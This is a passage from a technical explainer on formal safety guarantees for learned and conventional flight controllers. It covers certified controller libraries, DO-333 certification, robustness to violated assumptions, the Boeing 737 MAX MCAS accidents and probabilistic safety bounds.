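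Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, close this gap by requiring one region for all controllers. Let e be the list of 14 tracking errors, such as the errors in position and velocity. They look for a single matrix P that defines an overall measure of error,

V(e) = eᵀPe

such that every controller reduces V on the surface V = ρ. The set V ≤ ρ is then forward invariant, by the same argument as for a safe set with h = ρ − V. Switching can't take the quadrotor out of it, because a switch changes neither the state nor V.

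Their library contains 81 controllers, which differ in how strongly they react to errors. In simulation, a neural network picked one every tenth of a second while a 1.5-kilogram quadrotor flew about 1.1 metres to a new position and hovered there. The average hovering error was 10.9 millimetres, 18% less than the 13.3 millimetres for a fixed controller from the middle of the library. The quadrotor never left the region in another 700 runs, many of which started close to the region's edge.

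The proof assumes that the model is exact, that there is no wind, that measurements arrive without delay and that the motors never reach their limits. Tsai and colleagues tested departures from these assumptions only in simulation, with a looser definition of safety that required the quadrotor to stay at least 15 centimetres above the ground, stay within 6 metres sideways and tilt by no more than 60 degrees.

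By this definition, the quadrotor remained safe in winds of up to 3 m/s, with changes to its mass, inertia and motor strength, and with a sensor delay of 60 milliseconds. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, no controller kept it safe. The benefit of learning also became less reliable. When the mass, inertia and motor strength differed from the model, the runs that reached the target had an average hovering error of 5.0 centimetres with learning and 3.9 centimetres with the fixed controller.

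The shared region restricts which controllers the library may contain. Tsai and colleagues also trained a network on a library of more varied controllers, for which their calculation found no shared region. In normal conditions, this network hovered slightly less accurately than the one with the certified library, so the restriction didn't visibly reduce accuracy. In a 2 m/s wind, the network with the more varied library reached the target on time in every run, compared with 82% of runs for the certified one. With a 60-millisecond delay, however, it was safe in only 2% of runs, while the certified one was safe in all of them. The comparison doesn't show how well a controller with no restrictions could have flown.

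The main advantage for certification is that retraining the network can't invalidate the proof, because the new version still chooses among the same 81 controllers. A directly verified network needs a new proof every time its weights change.

### Certification credit under DO-333

DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, lets a team use proofs instead of many of the reviews and tests that DO-178C otherwise requires. The team can prove that requirements are consistent, that the design satisfies them and that the code implements the design. Airbus had replaced some unit tests with proofs on the A380 before the supplement appeared in 2011.

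The team has to show that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it could be false. The team must also justify every assumption and qualify any tool whose answers it relies on without checking. A verifier that gave 94 incorrect answers in a competition would be hard to qualify. Proofs don't replace all testing, because the team still has to run the software on the actual hardware.

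A proof about a frozen network fits one of the uses of DO-333 well, although DO-333 was not written for neural networks. A sound proof that the two-neuron network obeys the barrier rule could count as evidence that the software meets this requirement. EASA asked for a similar check of the trained model against its requirements in its first draft guidance on machine learning. For that check, Brat proposed Prophecy, a NASA tool that finds regions of inputs where a network appears to behave consistently and then tries to prove that it does.

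The proof would not solve the traceability problem, because it doesn't show why the weights are 0.2 and 0.1. It also wouldn't automatically replace the coverage measurements that are nearly meaningless for a network. DO-333 allows an alternative, but only if the team shows, among other things, that its requirements are complete. The barrier rule alone would not be enough, because a network that always commanded a climb of 20 m/s would also satisfy it. The team would need to specify what the aircraft should do at each height. The ten ACAS Xu properties also cover only parts of the networks' behaviour.

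The library approach fits DO-333 better. Its controllers are short formulas that engineers can trace to requirements, and the proof of the shared region needs only matrix calculations. The team could argue that a bad choice by the network affects performance but not safety, so the network could be held to a lower assurance level. Regulators would have to accept that argument, and the EASA policy described earlier suggests that EASA may not.

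DO-333 also covers only the software. The system safety assessment and flight tests have to determine whether the real aircraft, with its delays and motor limits, behaves like the model in the proof.

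## What happens when the assumptions behind a worst-case guarantee are wrong?

When an assumption behind a worst-case guarantee fails, the theorem no longer rules out any outcome, including a crash. The main objection to worst-case guarantees is therefore that they are only as good as the evidence for their assumptions, and much of that evidence is statistical. The usual reply is that engineers can check the assumptions separately from the controller, and can design the controller so that a small violation of them does little harm.

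### From a theorem to a failure rate

Suppose a proof shows that the aircraft stays above its floor whenever the assumptions hold and the equipment and code work as specified. Harm is then possible only if at least one of these conditions fails, so

P(harm) ≤ P(an assumption fails) + P(the equipment or code fails)

If downdraughts exceed the assumed limit of 5 m/s once in 10,000 flight hours, the proof alone cannot guarantee a failure rate below 10⁻⁴ per hour, even with perfect equipment and code. That rate is 100,000 times aviation's target for a catastrophic failure condition. The real rate may be much lower, because an aircraft in cruise can lose some height without danger, but the proof does not cover flights on which the limit is exceeded.

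The team could raise the downdraught limit to 15 m/s. This would increase the margin D/α from 50 to 150 metres, and the aircraft would have to be able to climb at 15 m/s. The strongest thunderstorm downdraughts would still exceed the limit, as they reach about 30 m/s. To show from recordings alone that downdraughts exceed the limit less than once in a billion hours, the team would need 3.0 billion hours of wind data in which they never exceed it, as many hours as it would need to test the controller directly.

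The wind limit is only one of several assumptions. If the limits on wind, sensor error, computing delay and model error are each exceeded once in a million hours, the bound is already 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Cosner, whose thesis develops barrier functions, writes that the theory normally assumes a perfectly known model and state. He warns that these assumptions rarely hold in practice and can lead to "false confidence".

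### Evidence for the assumptions

Physical limits, as well as recordings, can provide evidence for an assumption. Air cannot flow through the ground, so downdraughts weaken close to flat terrain, and a motor cannot produce more than its maximum torque. Operating rules can also help make an assumption true. An airline that keeps its aircraft away from thunderstorms avoids most of the strongest downdraughts. Other assumptions, such as the smoothness limit in Gaussian-process bounds, are harder to relate to anything physical.

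Engineers can also check an assumption about the wind without flying the learned controller. The records must come from the heights and routes that the new controller will fly, but they can come from other aircraft, and they remain useful after the team retrains the network. If a fleet recorded 100 million hours without a downdraught above the limit, the team could be 95% confident that such downdraughts occur less than 3 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour. That is still 30 times the target, but no team could collect as much data with a new controller before putting it into service.

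The controller can monitor some assumptions in flight. *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) describes a controller that continuously estimates the disturbance and uses this estimate in its barrier condition, with a margin for estimation error. For the aircraft, suppose the estimator reduces its error exponentially at a rate of 2 per second, and the wind changes by at most 1 m/s every second. Once the initial error has died away, the estimate stays within 0.5 m/s of the true wind. The controller can then guard against the present wind instead of the worst possible one. But the method requires limits on the disturbance and its rate of change, so an abrupt gust can break the guarantee.

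A monitor that detects a breach can hand control to a backup controller, as long as the aircraft still has enough height for the backup manoeuvre.

### How far a breach can take the aircraft

Suppose the designer has assumed a limit of 5 m/s, and the aircraft meets a steady downdraught of 8 m/s. The controller still obeys its rule, u ≥ −0.1z + 5, so

dz/dt = u − 8 ≥ −0.1z − 3

The right-hand side is zero at z = −30, so by the same argument as for errors in the learned wind model, an aircraft that starts above the floor never sinks more than 30 metres below it.

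This is the input-to-state safety mentioned earlier. In general, if the disturbance exceeds its limit by enough to make h fall faster by e, the set h ≥ −e/α remains forward invariant. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, developed the theory for control barrier functions after several practical failures. In earlier experiments, small sensing errors had pushed cars out of narrow lanes, and delays had caused collisions between robots. Engineers usually added a buffer, but had no way to calculate how large it should be. (*Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (2021) uses the name "disturbance-to-state safety" and traces such designs back to 2006.)

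A short breach of an assumption does less harm than a sustained one. An aircraft that has levelled off at 50 metres in calm air takes about 10 seconds to reach the floor in the 8 m/s downdraught. If the downdraught lasts only 3 seconds, the aircraft sinks to 29 metres and then recovers.

The 30-metre limit also depends on how fast the aircraft can climb. At 30 metres below the floor, the rule commands a climb of 8 m/s, which cancels the downdraught. If the aircraft can climb at only 6 m/s, it keeps sinking at 2 m/s and the limit no longer applies. This design also saves no height overall, since it needs 50 metres above the floor and 30 below instead of 80 above. Its advantage is that the designer knows how serious a breach of a given size would be, and can decide whether there is enough space below the floor.

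Not every safe controller degrades this gradually. Kolathaya and Ames give the example

dx/dt = −x + x²u

with the safe set x ≤ 2. With u = 0 the system stays safe. But if an actuator error adds a constant 1 to the command, a system that starts at x = 2 grows without limit in less than one unit of time. If the controller instead commands u = −x², the same error cannot take x above 2.25. The designer therefore has to build in this kind of robustness and prove it.

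The designer also has to estimate how large the errors can be. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) lists slow actuators, delays, rounded or limited commands, and noise as reasons why the command a machine receives may differ from the one its controller computed. It calls finding an upper bound on these errors an important step in the design.

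### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes resulted from false sensor readings and a false assumption about pilots. The aircraft's new, larger engines tended to push its nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS used only one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, and when the measured angle exceeded a threshold, it moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

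The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* describes both flights. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20° higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots countered it, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed again. This happened more than 20 times in six minutes before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5°, about 59° above the right one. That crash killed 157 people.

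Boeing had assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unintended MCAS command. KNKT, the Indonesian committee that investigated the Lion Air crash, puts the assumed response time at three seconds. Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the tail, but not simulated the false sensor reading that might cause the movement. On the real flights, the false reading also made the captain's control column shake and triggered warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots faced several apparent problems at once.

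The assumption held on the previous flight of the same Lion Air aircraft, when another crew faced the same fault, switched off the electric trim that MCAS was using, and landed safely.

Boeing classed unintended MCAS activation as "major" instead of catastrophic because it expected pilots to counter the fault. According to the KNKT report, this classification did not require the detailed failure analysis that could have revealed the danger of relying on one sensor. The probability analysis also left out human error, although it relied on pilots to counter failures. Suppose a sensor gives a false high reading once in 100,000 hours. This causes no accidents if pilots always recover, but if they fail half the time, it causes one every 200,000 hours, which is 5,000 times the target rate.

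Investigators disagree about how much the pilots contributed to the Ethiopian crash. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), the Ethiopian report blamed only Boeing. American and French investigators accepted Boeing's role but also considered pilot error a critical factor.

The MCAS accidents show that determinism in the avionics sense offers no protection against a false input, because deterministic software responds to the same false input in the same wrong way every time. They are not evidence against learned controllers or worst-case theorems, since MCAS was conventional software and nobody had proved forward invariance for it.

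The accidents also do not show that a probabilistic analysis would have been better. According to KNKT, Boeing treated the loss of one air data sensor and a false reading from another as independent events, and found the combination beyond extremely improbable. But a single false reading was enough to activate MCAS. A worst-case analysis that allowed the sensor to report any angle would have covered the readings on both flights, although it would still have needed a realistic assumption about the pilots.

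The aircraft returned to service with several changes (FAA, 2020). The software now compares both sensors, so it can detect a false reading before acting on it. It pushes the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too high, and always leaves the pilots enough control to counter the push. The FAA also required that safe flight after a failure of the tail's control system not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

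### Limited sensor errors

A barrier rule can allow for sensor errors if their size has a known limit. Suppose the altimeter may be wrong by up to 10 metres. If it reads 10 metres too high, the ordinary rule can let the aircraft sink to 10 metres below the floor. The designer can prevent this by assuming that the true height is always 10 metres below the reading, ẑ:

u ≥ −0.1(ẑ − 10) + 5

In calm air, the aircraft now levels off at a reading of 60 metres, which means a true height between 50 and 70 metres.

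*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) extends this idea to general systems. The controller calculates the barrier condition at the estimated state, and then adds enough margin to cover every state consistent with the measurement. The condition becomes

(predicted rate of change of h) − a − b|u| ≥ −αh

where a and b are both proportional to the largest possible sensing error. The term a covers errors in h and in the system's own motion. For the aircraft, a is 0.1 × 10 = 1 m/s and b is zero, which gives the rule above. With perfect sensors, both terms vanish and the ordinary condition returns.

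The term b matters when a sensing error makes the effect of a command uncertain. Suppose an airspeed error could make a climb command only 80% as effective as expected, so b = 0.2. The controller must then command 7.5 m/s to be sure of climbing at 6 m/s.

A large error limit can make a system too cautious to do its job. *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control* (Van Dolderen, 2025) gives the example of a robot that stops in front of a gap it could safely pass through. The paper's method uses a smaller margin where the robot's sensors work well, and it reduced conservatism by up to 68.5% in simulation. The worst-case guarantee still holds as long as the local error limits are correct. To pass through very narrow gaps, the method can also ignore the most extreme estimates of how fast the barrier terms change. The robot slows down to compensate,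 but the worst-case guarantee no longer applies.

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* instead adds terms to the barrier condition so that the original safe set stays invariant when sensing errors are small. Larger terms give a stronger theoretical guarantee, but if they are too large, the commands fluctuate drastically in response to tiny changes in the estimated state.

Newer methods still need an error limit. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) assumes a known limit, which the designer might derive from the mathematics of the estimator or calculate with verification tools. Such methods suit ordinary noise better than a broken sensor. A limit wide enough to include the 59° disagreement on the Ethiopian flight would make the angle-of-attack reading almost useless to the controller, so protection against failures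 of that size has to come from comparing several sensors.

### Random disturbances without a limit

No finite limit covers every gust if the wind follows a bell curve. Suppose the average vertical wind in each second is independent of the others and follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 m/s. A downdraught stronger than 5 m/s then occurs about once every 970 hours.

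Cosner and colleagues argue that absolute guarantees are impossible for systems with unbounded noise, because such a system will almost surely leave any bounded safe set if it runs forever. They instead limit the probability that it leaves within a fixed time. Cosner calls this a middle ground between conservative absolute guarantees and methods that perform well but have no formal guarantee. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) also replaces strict safety with a probability of staying safe over a fixed period when uncertainty is unbounded.

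Under this approach, the controller has to keep h from falling too fast on average:

E[h(next step)] ≥ (1 − γ) h(now)

Here E is the average over all possible gusts. If h never exceeds some maximum M, then

P(the system leaves the safe set within K steps) ≤ 1 − (h(x₀)/M)(1 − γ)^K

where x₀ is the starting state. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves bounds of this kind using supermartingales, which are random quantities whose expected next value is never higher than their current value.

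A gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game is a supermartingale. A gambler who starts with £1 and cannot go into debt has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching £20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at £20 would end up with more than £1 on average, which is impossible in such a game. This bound is an example of Ville's inequality, and *SCARCE* (2026) contains a short formal proof along the same lines.

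For a control system, the quantity that corresponds to the gambler's money after k steps is

W = M − (1 − γ)^(K − k) h

W is never negative because h never exceeds M. The condition on the average of h keeps the expected value of W from rising. If the system leaves the safe set, h is negative and W exceeds M. By Ville's inequality, the probability of this is at most the starting value of W divided by M, which gives the bound.

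For the aircraft, h is the height above the floor, with anything above 10 metres counted as 10, so M = 10. The controller updates its command once a second, and γ = 0.0001. If the aircraft starts at 10 metres or higher, the probability of sinking through the floor is at most 5.8% in ten minutes and 30% in an hour. If it starts at 5 metres, the ten-minute probability is at most 53%.

As *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) points out, such a bound approaches 1 as time passes. This is the main reason the bound in the drone simulation described earlier was 82%. That controller used γ = 0.0025 and updated its command 666 times in two seconds, which reduces (1 − γ)^K to 0.19. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* instead uses Freedman's inequality, which also accounts for how far h can jump in one step and how much it varies.

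To meet the condition with γ = 0.0001, the aircraft has to fly slightly higher than 10 metres. Heights above 10 metres don't increase h, so gusts can only lower its average. If the controller always aims to be at 12.7 metres one second later, gusts reduce h by about a millimetre on average, which is just small enough to meet the condition.

To limit the risk over a one-hour flight to 10⁻⁹, γ must be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹³. An aircraft that can climb at 7 m/s achieves this by aiming for 16.6 metres instead of 12.7. This much stronger guarantee requires little extra height because extreme gusts are very rare under a bell curve.

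But, as with the simulated flight hours, the result depends on the assumed distribution of rare gusts. If the real wind also included a 20 m/s downdraught for one second in every ten million, the aircraft would sink below the floor about once in 2,800 hours instead of once in a billion hours.
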